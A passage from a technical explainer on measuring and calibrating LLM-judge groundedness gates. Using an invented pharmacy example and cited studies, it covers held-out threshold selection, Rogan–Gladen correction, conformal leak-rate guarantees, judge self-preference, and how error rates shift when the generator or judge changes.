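An operator who tries many settings and keeps the best one will usually overestimate how good it is. Suppose the pharmacy tests ten judge prompts on the same 50 ungrounded answers. Each prompt has a true leak rate of 20%, and their errors are independent. The number of leaks will vary by chance around ten, and the luckiest prompt will typically leak about six. The pharmacy would adopt that prompt expecting a leak rate of 12%, but the rate in use would be 20%.

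The same happens with thresholds, though usually to a smaller degree, because neighbouring thresholds lead to nearly the same decisions. To avoid this, the operator splits the labelled answers into two sets, chooses the prompt, judge and threshold on the first, and measures the error rates on the second. If the operator makes another adjustment because of a disappointing result on the second set, that set has influenced the choice, and the final test needs new labelled answers.

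Zeloni and colleagues followed this procedure when they chose between GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o. They decided in advance that the main criterion would be MCC at their existing threshold of 0.8. They then compared the two judges on 300 answers from the benchmark's validation data and reported results on 1,200 separate test answers. They used a bootstrap to calculate an interval for each result. This meant drawing 1,000 new samples of the same size from the test answers, with repeats allowed, recalculating the result for each sample, and taking the middle 95% of the recalculated results as the interval.

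Related answers should stay together in both steps. If 40 of the pharmacy's answers are about the same leaflet and half are in each set, the second set is partly a copy of the first. Those 40 answers also provide less information than 40 answers about different leaflets would. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had this problem because its 65,704 pairs of review comments came from only 82 scientific papers. Its bootstrap draws whole papers instead of single pairs, so the interval reflects the number of papers.

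### Correcting the judge's pass rate

Once the pharmacy knows its gate's error rates, it can estimate how many answers are grounded in a new batch that nobody has labelled. The judge's pass rate alone is a poor estimate, because it includes leaks and omits false blocks. If g is the true share of grounded answers, F the false-block rate and L the leak rate, then:

pass rate = g(1 − F) + (1 − g)L

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for g. The result is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which two statisticians published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

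g = (pass rate − L) / (1 − F − L)

The pharmacy's gate passes 86.5% of answers, with a false-block rate of 10% and a leak rate of 20%:

g = (0.865 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.665 / 0.70 = 0.95

So 95% of the answers are grounded, which matches the hand count. The raw pass rate is too low here because false blocks outnumber leaks. It would be too high with a much worse generator. If only 40% of answers were grounded, the gate would pass 48%. For this gate, the pass rate equals the share of grounded answers only when that share is two thirds.

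The correction needs a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in the error rates as well as in the pass rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for one. Its main part is the variance of the estimate:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − g)² × L(1 − L)/m₀ + g² × F(1 − F)/m₁] / (1 − F − L)²

Here p is the pass rate among n judged answers, m₀ is the number of labelled ungrounded answers and m₁ is the number of labelled grounded answers. Judging more answers reduces only the first term. Suppose the judge passes 86.5% of 10,000 new answers, and we estimate its error rates from the pharmacy's 50 answers labelled ungrounded and 950 labelled grounded. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues add, the interval for the grounded share is about 92% to 98%.

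The 1,000 human labels alone give a narrower interval for the month they came from, about 93.5% to 96.3%. The correction is useful in later months, when the pharmacy has new verdicts but no new labels. Lee and colleagues also derive a condition for when judging a very large number of answers gives a better estimate than using all the labels for a direct count. If 95% of answers are grounded and the judge's two error rates are equal, both rates must be below about 4% to meet it. None of the seven judges they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

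In simulations with a leak rate of 30%, a false-block rate of 10% and 200 labels, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, but they can be wide. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, their average width was 18 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model being evaluated.

The best mix of labels depends on what the operator wants to measure. When the pharmacy estimates its overall grounded share, uncertainty about the false-block rate matters most, because nearly all its answers are grounded. Labelling 500 answers of each kind would have widened the interval for that share to about 91% to 99%, but it would have measured the leak rate far more precisely than labelling only 50 ungrounded answers.

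With very few labels, the correction can give impossible results. If the gate passed 92% of a batch, the formula would put the grounded share at 103%, a sign that the estimated error rates don't fit that batch. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one catalogue had only three labelled examples of products that didn't exist, and three of its four corrected rates were below zero. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that 48 labelled examples per condition are too few for a precise corrected rate. It also does not treat an error rate as zero just because the labelled set contained no errors.

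*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that a weak judge makes the correction unstable because it divides by Youden's J. If J is 0.1, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a ten-point error in the result.

A simpler correction adds the average difference between human labels and judge verdicts to the new pass rate. In the pharmacy's labelled set, that difference is 95% − 86.5% = 8.5 points. This correction works as long as the base rate stays the same. If the generator deteriorates until 20% of its answers are ungrounded, the gate will pass 76%. Adding 8.5 points gives 84.5%, but Rogan–Gladen gives the correct rate, (0.76 − 0.20)/0.70 = 80%. Rogan–Gladen works only if the two error rates stay the same, and a change of generator can alter them.

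### What a weak judge adds to human labels

von Däniken and colleagues tested how much a judge's verdicts add when some human labels are already available. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers of Apertus, a small open model, to questions that require facts from two documents. The judge accepted 88% of the correct answers, but also 43% of the wrong ones. It therefore put the share of correct answers at 57%, when the real share was 30%. Rogan–Gladen recovers nearly the right figure: (0.57 − 0.43)/(0.88 − 0.43) ≈ 31%.

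The correction removes the bias but can't add information that the verdicts lack. With 200 human labels, the 95% interval for how often the generator behaved properly was 0.094 wide. Adding 5,000 answers labelled only by the judge narrowed it to 0.080, and the average error of the estimate barely changed. Because an interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, about 75 more human labels would have had the same effect on the width. For the share of correct answers, the 5,000 verdicts helped only as much as about 35 more human labels.

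This was an old, inexpensive judge, and it assessed correctness and whether the evidence was sufficient, not groundedness. A better judge would add more. An operator can easily repeat the calculation for any judge and use it to decide whether to pay for more verdicts or more labelling.

### Thresholds with a guaranteed leak rate

The pharmacy could also choose an acceptable leak rate first and calculate the threshold from it. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, does this without assuming a particular shape for the score distribution.

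Suppose the pharmacy has 99 labelled ungrounded answers and blocks every answer that the judge scores at or below the 95th lowest of their scores. A new ungrounded answer is equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions that the 99 scores create (below the lowest, between two neighbours, or above the highest). It leaks only if it lands in one of the top five, so the expected leak rate is at most 5%.

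In general, with n ungrounded answers and a target leak rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. A target of 5% needs at least 19 ungrounded answers. With 18, the rule gives position 19, which doesn't exist, so the gate has to block everything. The gate also blocks answers that tie with the cut-off score, which can block many grounded answers if the judge often gives the same score.

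The guarantee covers leaks but not false blocks. With the pharmacy's 50 ungrounded answers, a 5% target puts the cut-off at the 49th lowest score. Three of the 50 scored above 0.9, so the cut-off is also above 0.9, and the gate would block more than 40% of grounded answers.

The 5% is also an average over all the labelled sets the pharmacy might have collected. About one in 20 such sets of 99 answers would give a real leak rate above 9%. To be 95% confident that its own gate leaks no more than 5%, the pharmacy has to block every answer that scores at or below the 98th lowest score, so that only one of the 99 gets through.

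The guarantee assumes that new ungrounded answers and their scores come from the same source as the labelled ones. Statisticians call this exchangeability. If someone shuffled a new answer in with the 99 old ones, you couldn't pick it out by its score. Replacing the generator or the judge breaks this assumption. A new generator may make subtler mistakes that score higher, so that 15 in 100 land above the threshold instead of five. A new judge may score the same mistakes differently, and then the 95th lowest of the old scores is no longer a valid threshold. In both cases the software will keep running with the old threshold, but the guarantee no longer applies. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* states that any change to the task, the generator or the judge requires new calibration.

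Some changes do no damage. The judge in that study could search the web, so its evidence changed over time. When the researchers repeated the searches about three months later, on average fewer than half of the top three pages were the same. The error rates still stayed below their targets, probably because the new pages were about as useful as the old ones.

### What the guarantees cost

Even a perfect judge has to withhold some answers to meet a strict target. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives the minimum share as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the share of all answers that are wrong and α is the largest share of delivered answers that may be wrong. With 24% wrong and a target of 10%, the minimum is 15.6%. For the pharmacy, reducing ungrounded answers from 5% to 1.2% of deliveries requires blocking at least 3.9% of answers. Its gate blocks 13.5% because its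 judge is imperfect.

Three studies have tested gates with such guarantees. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) applied a conformal threshold to a detector called Conformal RAG Guardrails. Faria and colleagues used one to decide which claims their legal assistant may include in an opinion. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, small LLM judges checked answers to general-knowledge questions and could decline to give a verdict. In the rows for that study, one 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, is both generator and judge.

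| Gate and test data | What the target limits | Target | Achieved | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha: wrong answers swapped in from other questions | leak rate | 5% | 4.2% | no grounded answers blocked |
| Sinha: WikiBio, GPT-3 biographies | leak rate | 5% | 3.5% | 50% of grounded answers blocked |
| Sinha: RAGTruth, answers from several LLMs | leak rate | 5% | 5.5% | 88% of grounded answers blocked |
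| Sinha: HaluEval, ChatGPT answers | leak rate | 5% | 5.5% | 100% of grounded answers blocked |
| Faria and colleagues: labour law | wrongly accepted claims | 10% | 8.1% | 12.4% of claims rejected |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*: TriviaQA | wrong verdicts among those given | 10% | 8% | 37% of answers deferred |
| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*: HotpotQA | wrong verdicts among those given | 10% | 5% | 96% of answers deferred |
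| *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*: HotpotQA | wrong verdicts among those given | 20% | 18% | 26% of answers deferred |

All three gates met their targets or came close, but the costs range from nothing to almost every answer.

Sinha's detector combines the similarity between answer and evidence with a score from a small model that tests whether one text follows from another, and doesn't use an LLM judge. It easily catches answers swapped in from other questions, because they differ so much from the evidence. Real hallucinations use the same vocabulary as the source and score nearly the same as grounded answers. On HaluEval the detector blocked every grounded answer and let 5.5% of the hallucinations through, so its J was slightly negative. An operator who filled a labelled set with swapped answers would have expected a nearly perfect gate.

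Sinha also tried GPT-4o-mini as a judge on HaluEval. It blocked 7% of grounded answers but caught only 67% of hallucinations, a leak rate of 33%. At roughly the same leak rate, the detector blocked about 78% of grounded answers, so the LLM judge was clearly better. But nobody calibrated the judge to the 5% target, so we don't know how many grounded answers it would have had to block to reach it.

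The gate in LabourCrew scores each claim mainly by checking whether the cited passages exist and whether the quotations match them word for word, then accepts claims that score above a threshold chosen from labelled examples. When an LLM made the decision directly, without a calibrated threshold, it wrongly accepted 14.7% of claims, compared with 8.1% with the threshold. The gate rejected 12.4% of claims, but 99% of questions still received an opinion. That 99% understates the effect of the rejections, because the system releases an opinion if even one claim is accepted.

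The LabourCrew target is also weaker than a limit on the leak rate, because its formula, as written, limits the share of all claims that are both unfaithful and accepted. If only 8% of claims were unfaithful, a gate that accepted everything would meet the 10% target. A per-claim limit also allows a higher error rate for whole answers. If each claim had an independent 8.1% chance of being wrongly accepted, about a third of five-claim opinions would contain at least one such claim. Faria and colleagues assume, but didn't test, that their labelled claims resemble those the system will check in use.

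*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* sets one limit on both kinds of wrong verdict combined. As with plain accuracy, a judge that passes every answer can meet that limit if few answers are ungrounded. A pharmacy worried about leaks should set its target on the leak rate instead.

The proof in that study covers a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, one for verdicts from the judge's own knowledge and one for verdicts after a web search. The method instead tries many pairs on the labelled answers and keeps the one that defers the fewest answers, so the proof does not cover the chosen pair. The study offers a stricter version that corrects for this selection. In the main experiments, average error on separate test answers stayed at or below the target for all 32 combinations of generator, judge and dataset.

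Another LLM labelled the answers by comparing each one with a reference answer, so the limits apply to disagreement with that LLM. The labelling rule had a large effect on how many answers received verdicts. On one dataset, with a 14-billion-parameter judge and a target of 15%, the system gave verdicts on 56% of answers when the LLM supplied the labels. It gave none when only exact matches with the reference counted as correct, because that rule marked many good answers as wrong and made the judge look less accurate.

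The system deferred fewer answers when it had more labelled examples. On HotpotQA with a target of 20%, it deferred 45% of answers with 200 examples, 30% with 500 and 26% with 1,000. Another 500 examples reduced this only to 23%.

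## When the generator changes

The pharmacy now replaces the model that writes its answers and keeps the same judge and threshold. The gate's error rates, a 10% false-block rate and a 20% leak rate, were measured on the old model's answers. The new model may give ungrounded answers more or less often, make mistakes that are harder to spot, or write in a different length or style. It may also be from the same model family as the judge, which could then score its answers too generously.

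### A better model with a worse gate

In another invented example, 20 of the new model's 1,000 answers are ungrounded, instead of 50. These mistakes are subtle, and the judge misses half of them. The new model also paraphrases where the old one quoted, and the judge wrongly blocks 20% of its grounded answers. The table adds these changes one at a time.

| | Leaks | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 (20% of 50) | 95 (10% of 950) |
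| Fewer ungrounded answers | 4 (20% of 20) | 98 (10% of 980) |
| Subtler mistakes as well | 10 (50% of 20) | 98 (10% of 980) |
| Different style as well | 10 (50% of 20) | 196 (20% of 980) |

Customers receive as many ungrounded answers as before and 71 fewer good ones. Youden's J falls from 0.70 to 0.30. If each leak counts as 20 false blocks, the weighted error total rises from 295 to 396. Without a gate, the new model's total would be 400, so at this threshold the gate is barely worth running.

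Someone reading the pharmacy's logs could wrongly conclude that the new model gives more ungrounded answers, because the gate now blocks 206 answers in 1,000 instead of 135. A release gate that compared the two models' pass rates could reject the better model.

### How often models are ungrounded

Public leaderboards roughly show how base rates differ between models. Vectara asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles, using only the text provided. Its detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. According to dev.co's *hallucination leaderboard*, Vectara last updated the results in May 2026 and uses HHEM-2.3, which may perform differently from the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open.

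*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on long answers that had to be based on a given document. Tamber and colleagues report that the first version of this test used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges. The December 2025 version uses improved judges. A third set of rates comes from *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which used FaithJudge, the method that gives o3-mini human-labelled examples, as the judge.

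The table gives the share of answers that failed each test. The HHEM figures date from late 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro had just come out.

| Model | FaithJudge, 2025 | HHEM, late 2025 | FACTS Grounding, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | – | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | – | 30.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | – | 54.4% |
| GPT-5 | – | over 10% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | – | – | 50.0% |
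| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | over 10% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 37.9% |

Newer models have since overtaken most of these, but the results still show that a newer version isn't necessarily better grounded. GPT-5.1 failed the FACTS test far more often than GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro failed somewhat more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points. Gemini 3 Pro still had the best overall score on the FACTS leaderboard because it did much better at recalling facts and using a search tool. An operator who upgrades to a generally more capable model can therefore end up with a higher base rate of ungrounded answers.

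The rates also depend heavily on the test. GPT-4.1 failed 12% of the time on one test and 54% on another, because the tasks, documents and judges all differ. Vectara found higher rates for longer and more complex articles, and much higher rates when it replaced its original articles with harder ones. It also leaves refusals out of its rates, so a model that declines the difficult articles looks better, although a separate "answer rate" shows the refusals. The pharmacy can't use any of these numbers as its own base rate, but they may help it decide which models to try.

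These rankings assume that the judge makes the same errors on every model's answers. Tamber and colleagues compared the order of ten models on Vectara's earlier leaderboard with their order according to human labels. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, while FaithJudge put six in the wrong order. The leaderboard used a wider set of articles than the human labelers did, so HHEM's errors don't explain every reversal. But with about a third of the pairs in the wrong order, a small difference between two models on such a leaderboard means little.

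### Subtler mistakes

As generators improve, their obvious mistakes may disappear first, leaving the ones that judges find hardest to detect. Tamber and colleagues partly tested this by running the same judges on summaries from different generations of models. The table shows the judges' balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%.

| Who wrote the summaries | GPT-4o as judge | o3-mini as judge | Bespoke-MiniCheck |
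|---|---|---|---|
| Models from before ChatGPT (AggreFact) | 81.6% | 82.1% | 79.9% |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B (RAGTruth) | 82.6% | 79.8% | 79.4% |
| Ten mostly later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (FaithBench) | 65.9% | 68.8% | 55.7% |

GPT-4o's J falls from 0.63 in the first row to 0.32 in the last, and the MiniCheck detector is hardly better than guessing on FaithBench. Subtler mistakes by newer models probably explain part of the drop, but we can't tell how much from these results, because FaithBench was deliberately built from articles on which detectors disagreed. The middle row also counts against a simple trend, since the judges did about as well on GPT-4's generation as on much older models.

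### Length and style

If a judge scores answers claim by claim, a change in answer length can alter the error rates even when the judge makes no mistakes, because one false claim lowers the score of a longer answer less. With a threshold of 0.8 and one false claim in every ungrounded answer, moving from four claims per answer (a score of 0.75) to six (0.83) would raise the leak rate from 0% to 100%.

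False blocks, by contrast, become less common when answers grow from four claims to six. If the judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, independently of one another, it blocks a sound four-claim answer about 8% of the time, because one rejection is enough. It blocks a sound six-claim answer only if it rejects at least two claims, which happens about 0.6% of the time. With this threshold, longer answers therefore have much the same effect as a lower threshold.

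An operator can cause such changes without switching models, because the prompt and the retrieval set-up are part of the generator. Retrieving longer documents may raise the base rate, as it did on Vectara's leaderboard. A new prompt can lower it. In one pilot study, adding a single instruction removed most of the unsupported claims.

### Judges that favour their own models

If the pharmacy's judge and its new generator are both GPT models, the judge may score the generator's answers too high. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human ratings to separate bias from deserved high scores.

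The researchers had nine models answer 596 prompts and had the same models rate all 5,364 answers on six qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and faithfulness. Three trained people also rated every answer. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts a judge's rating from the average human rating, allowing for how lenient each judge is and how closely it follows human opinion. It also includes separate bonuses for the judge's own answers and for answers from the same family of models.

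In one simulated example, a judge's rating is 0.8 times the human rating, plus 0.25 if the judge wrote the answer. When people rate two answers 0.5 and the judge wrote one of them, it gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. Without the bonus, it would give both 0.40, however good its own answers were on average.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The increase for a judge's own answers was about 0.02, and most average ratings fell between 0.90 and 1.

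The results for faithfulness were less consistent. Mistral Large favoured its own answers more on faithfulness than on other qualities, but Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down sharply. People rated the nine models almost equally faithful, while the Llama judges gave lower scores than people did, especially to Llama's own answers. A gate that used Llama 3 8B to check itself could therefore have blocked too many grounded answers rather than let through too many ungrounded ones.

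But the human ratings of faithfulness are a weak standard of comparison. All three people agreed on 83% of the answers, but Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.15, because nearly all the ratings were high and chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. If the human ratings miss real differences in quality, those differences can show up as favouritism in the regression. Most of the prompts were also open questions, and the judges' instructions allowed outside knowledge when a task didn't have to be based on a text. Most models favoured themselves less on summaries, which are closer to what a groundedness gate checks. The summaries came from older datasets, though, so the judges may have been trained on that material.

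Spiliopoulou and colleagues also tested whether the judges were merely favouring long answers. Longer answers got higher ratings, but the link practically disappeared after the researchers allowed for the human ratings. Adding length to the regression barely changed the estimates of favouritism.

Even a bonus of 0.02 could change a gate's error rates. In the pharmacy's original data, 57 grounded and 10 ungrounded answers scored between 0.7 and 0.8. If they were spread evenly across that range, adding 0.02 to every score would lift about 11 grounded answers and two ungrounded ones over the threshold. The leak rate would rise from 20% to 24%, and the false-block rate would fall from 10% to about 9%.

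A constant preference does no harm while the generator stays the same, because a threshold chosen from labelled answers already allows for it. It becomes a problem when the pharmacy replaces a generator unrelated to the judge with a related one, or vice versa. Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest using human ratings, where available, to estimate how much the preference adds to the judge's scores, then subtracting that amount.

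Favouritism isn't universal either. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge a range of generators. As a judge, o3-mini found the fewest hallucinations in Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers. Gemini found 29 in o3-mini's answers and 31 in its own. The differences are small, so a slight bias is still possible. The models in both studies are old, so operators should test their current judge for favouritism.

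### One judge, two generators

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler measured how much a judge's error rates can shift when only the generator changes. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge benchmark. The judge received the question and the model's reasoning, but not the letter of its final answer, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct choice. MMLU-Pro has an answer key, so Fiedler could check every verdict.

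The study therefore tests correctness, not groundedness. The judge had no documents to compare the answer with and needed to know the subject. A groundedness judge has an easier task in that respect, so its error rates may vary less. Fiedler used two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. These are the results for biology:

| Judge | Generator | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Youden's J |
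|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | Gemma 3 | 25.4% | 65.2% | 0.09 |
| Mistral Large | Qwen 2.5 | 1.2% | 60.5% | 0.38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 | 25.4% | 56.5% | 0.18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 2.5 | 2.5% | 44.7% | 0.53 |

Mistral Large's verdicts gave some information about Qwen's answers but almost none about Gemma 3's, for which the 95% interval for J was −0.06 to 0.25. For both judges, the difference in J between the generators was too large to attribute to chance.

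Most of the difference came from correct answers that the judges rejected. Both judges rejected the same share of Gemma 3's correct answers, which suggests the cause was something in how Gemma 3 wrote them rather than a weakness of one judge. The results also show no sign that judges favor models from their own family, since Gemma 4 was much stricter with Gemma 3's answers than with Qwen's.

The difference was largest in biology. J was also lower on Gemma 3's answers in mathematics, law and engineering with both judges, but each of those differences could be due to chance. The two generators had similar accuracy in all four subjects, so similar accuracy doesn't guarantee that a judge will work equally well on two models.

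### Reusing an old correction

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the judge's error rates to turn a pass rate into an estimate of the true share of good answers. An operator who has measured those rates on labelled answers from the old generator may want to reuse them for the new one to avoid labelling again. Lee and colleagues showed that reuse is valid if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an answer is good, not on which model wrote it. To test what happens when that condition fails, Fiedler measured the error rates on Qwen's answers and applied them to both models.

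When two generators share one correction, the leak rate cancels out of the difference between them:

corrected difference = difference in pass rates / J

In biology, 76.6% of Gemma 3's answers were correct, compared with 71.8% of Qwen's. But Mistral Large passed only 69.9% of Gemma 3's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's, largely because it rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers. The raw verdicts therefore put Gemma 3 behind by 12.7 points, when it was actually ahead by 4.8. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.38 increased the apparent deficit to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49), because dividing by a number between 0 and 1 enlarges a difference without changing its sign.

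The corrected accuracy for Gemma 3 was 24%, less than a third of the true figure. The interval around the 33-point deficit doesn't reflect this error, because it accounts for having too few labels but not for having labels from the wrong generator.

The invented pharmacy has the same problem. Its new model passes the gate 79.4% of the time. With the old error rates, the correction gives

(0.794 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 0.85

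The pharmacy knows from its hand count that 95% of the old model's answers were grounded, so it would conclude that the new model is ten points worse. The new model is actually three points better, with 98% of its answers grounded.

Fiedler derives a formula for this error. In terms of false blocks and leaks, with g as the new generator's true grounded share, it is

error = [(1 − g) × change in leak rate − g × change in false-block rate] / old J

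For the pharmacy this is (0.02 × 0.30 − 0.98 × 0.10) / 0.70, or about −13 points. Nearly all of it comes from the false-block rate, because nearly all the answers are grounded. A one-point change in the false-block rate has 49 times the effect here of a one-point change in the leak rate. The false-block rate is also easier to measure, because a random sample of a few hundred of the new model's answers contains enough grounded ones to reveal a large rise. Measuring the new leak rate takes many more labels.

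The next table shows Gemma 3's lead over Qwen in all four subjects, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last column uses PPI++, a method that needs labelled answers from both generators. For each generator, PPI++ takes the share of labelled answers that are correct and adjusts it by a fraction of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the new answers and on the labelled ones. The fraction is smaller when the judge is worse.

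| Subject | True lead | Raw verdicts | Correction measured on Qwen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw verdicts in every subject. In law, Mistral Large's raw verdicts came close to the true gap between Gemma 3 and Qwen only by luck. It passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, when the true figures were 33% and 31%. It overestimated both models by almost the same amount, so the errors cancelled in the comparison. With Gemma 4 as the judge, the errors didn't cancel, and the raw verdicts put Gemma 3 four points behind Qwen.

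A check on J can give false reassurance, as it did in mathematics. The values for the two generators, 0.40 and 0.52, were close enough for the difference to be chance, but that didn't rule out a real difference. The models were practically tied, so even a small error was enough to make one look better. The interval around the shared correction put Gemma 3 between 3 and 16 points behind.

PPI++ came closest in biology, mathematics and engineering, using the same total number of labels as the shared correction. In biology it identified the right winner, but its estimate of the lead was three times too large, and its interval of 6 to 24 points missed the true value. Fiedler also tried Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates for each generator, which took twice as many labels. Its interval in biology ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, because dividing by a J close to zero magnifies sampling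 error. When a judge is this weak on the new generator's answers, the pharmacy would do better to rely on the human labels or find another judge.

### Detectors that carry over better

Some detectors vary much less from one generator to another. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) describes one that passes the source and the answer through a small open model and records the model's internal activity, such as how much weight it gives to the source while processing each word. A trained classifier turns these measurements into a probability that the answer is hallucinated. The method needs only text from the generator, so it also works with closed models.

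They tested it on RAGTruth, which has human labels for answers from six generators. The table gives the AUROC for their two best detectors, in the versions trained only on RAGTruth.

| Generator | Detector using Gemma 2 9B | Detector using Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.837 | 0.832 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.814 | 0.829 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.840 | 0.833 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.843 | 0.833 |
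| Llama 2 70B | 0.828 | 0.821 |

Versions trained on a wider mix of data scored between 0.80 and 0.83 on the same generators. The highest scores are for GPT-4, the strongest of the six generators, so these results show no sign that a better model's mistakes are harder to find. Singh and colleagues conclude that their detectors recognise a mismatch between answer and source, whichever model wrote the answer.

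That may be true, but the test is easier than replacing a generator because the detectors trained on other answers from the same six models. All six are several years old. On LLM-AggreFact, a collection the researchers kept out of training, the detectors' AUROC fell to between 0.73 and 0.77. The researchers attribute the drop to longer source documents, but the documents, tasks and generators all changed together, so we can't tell from this result how much each contributed.

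The threshold may also need to change even when the AUROC is stable. Singh and colleagues had to adjust their scores separately for different kinds of data. For some thresholds, the share of answers scoring below the threshold differed by more than 45 percentage points between RAGTruth and HaluEval, another collection of labelled answers.

The same could happen with a new generator. If the judge scored every answer from the pharmacy's new model 0.1 lower than a comparable answer from the old one, the AUROC would still be 0.90. But a threshold of 0.8 would have the same effect as a threshold of 0.9 had before, so the gate would block 40% of the grounded answers instead of 10%.

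## Different judges at the same threshold

Suppose the pharmacy keeps its original generator and replaces the judge. The threshold stays at 0.8 and the 1,000 labelled answers stay the same, so any change in the error rates comes from the judge. If the error rates rise because the new judge uses the scale differently but still ranks the answers well, a new threshold solves the problem. No threshold will help if the judge is poor at telling grounded answers from ungrounded ones.

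### A wrong threshold or a poor ranking

Two hypothetical judges could replace the old one. The stricter judge squares each of the old judge's scores, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.8 becomes 0.64. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the AUROC is still 0.90. The weaker judge has an AUROC of 0.60, and the table assumes that its scores for grounded and ungrounded answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

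| Judge | Threshold | False-block rate | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 0.8 | 10% | 20% |
| Stricter judge | 0.8 | 38% | 7% |
| Stricter judge | 0.64 | 10% | 20% |
| Weaker judge | chosen to keep the old false-block rate | 10% | 82% |
| Weaker judge | chosen to keep the old leak rate | 69% | 20% |

The pharmacy could find the 0.64 threshold without any labels. The old gate blocked 135 of the 1,000 answers, so the pharmacy could score the same answers with the stricter judge and pick the threshold that again blocks 135. With the weaker judge, the same method would also give 135 blocks, and the logs would look normal. Without labelled answers, the pharmacy couldn't tell that about 39 of the 50 ungrounded answers were getting through, compared with 10 before.

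With bell curves of equal width, the AUROC also determines the highest Youden's J that any threshold can reach:

best J = 2Φ(z/√2) − 1

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z is the value at which Φ(z) equals the AUROC.

| AUROC | Best J at any threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |

Real scores don't follow the formula exactly. For example, the pharmacy's old judge reaches a J of 0.70 with an AUROC of 0.90. Still, the formula gives a rough idea of how much a better threshold could achieve.

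### Borrowed thresholds

The clearest measurements of how far thresholds can differ come from a gate that doesn't check groundedness. In *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, Talukder and Haque (2026) studied an assistant that listens to a conversation and sometimes offers the user a hint of one to three words, such as a name the user is trying to remember. At each pause, a small gate model gives a score from 0 to 1, and the assistant offers a hint if the score reaches the threshold. A false alarm is a hint at a pause that didn't need one.

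They trained six gate models and tested them on the same 28,058 pauses, of which 12% needed a hint. For each model, they looked for the threshold at which it gave false alarms on 2% of the pauses that needed no hint.

| Gate model | Threshold for 2% false alarms | Share of needed hints offered |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.640 | 77% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.680 | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.710 | 70% |
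| SmolLM2 360M | 0.725 | 69% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.355 | 66% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.205 | 55% |

The models' thresholds vary by a factor of 3.5. SmolLM2 and Gemma 3 1B perform almost equally well, but one needs a threshold twice as high as the other. In the worst case, Gemma 3 270M lost 28 points of F1 (on a scale of 100) when it ran at another model's threshold. When each model's threshold was chosen on separate conversations, F1 was on average only 0.16 points lower than with the best threshold for the test data.

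The last column compares the models at the same share of false alarms. RoBERTa-large offered 77% of the needed hints and Gemma 3 270M only 55%, because Gemma ranks the pauses less well, which a better threshold can't fix.

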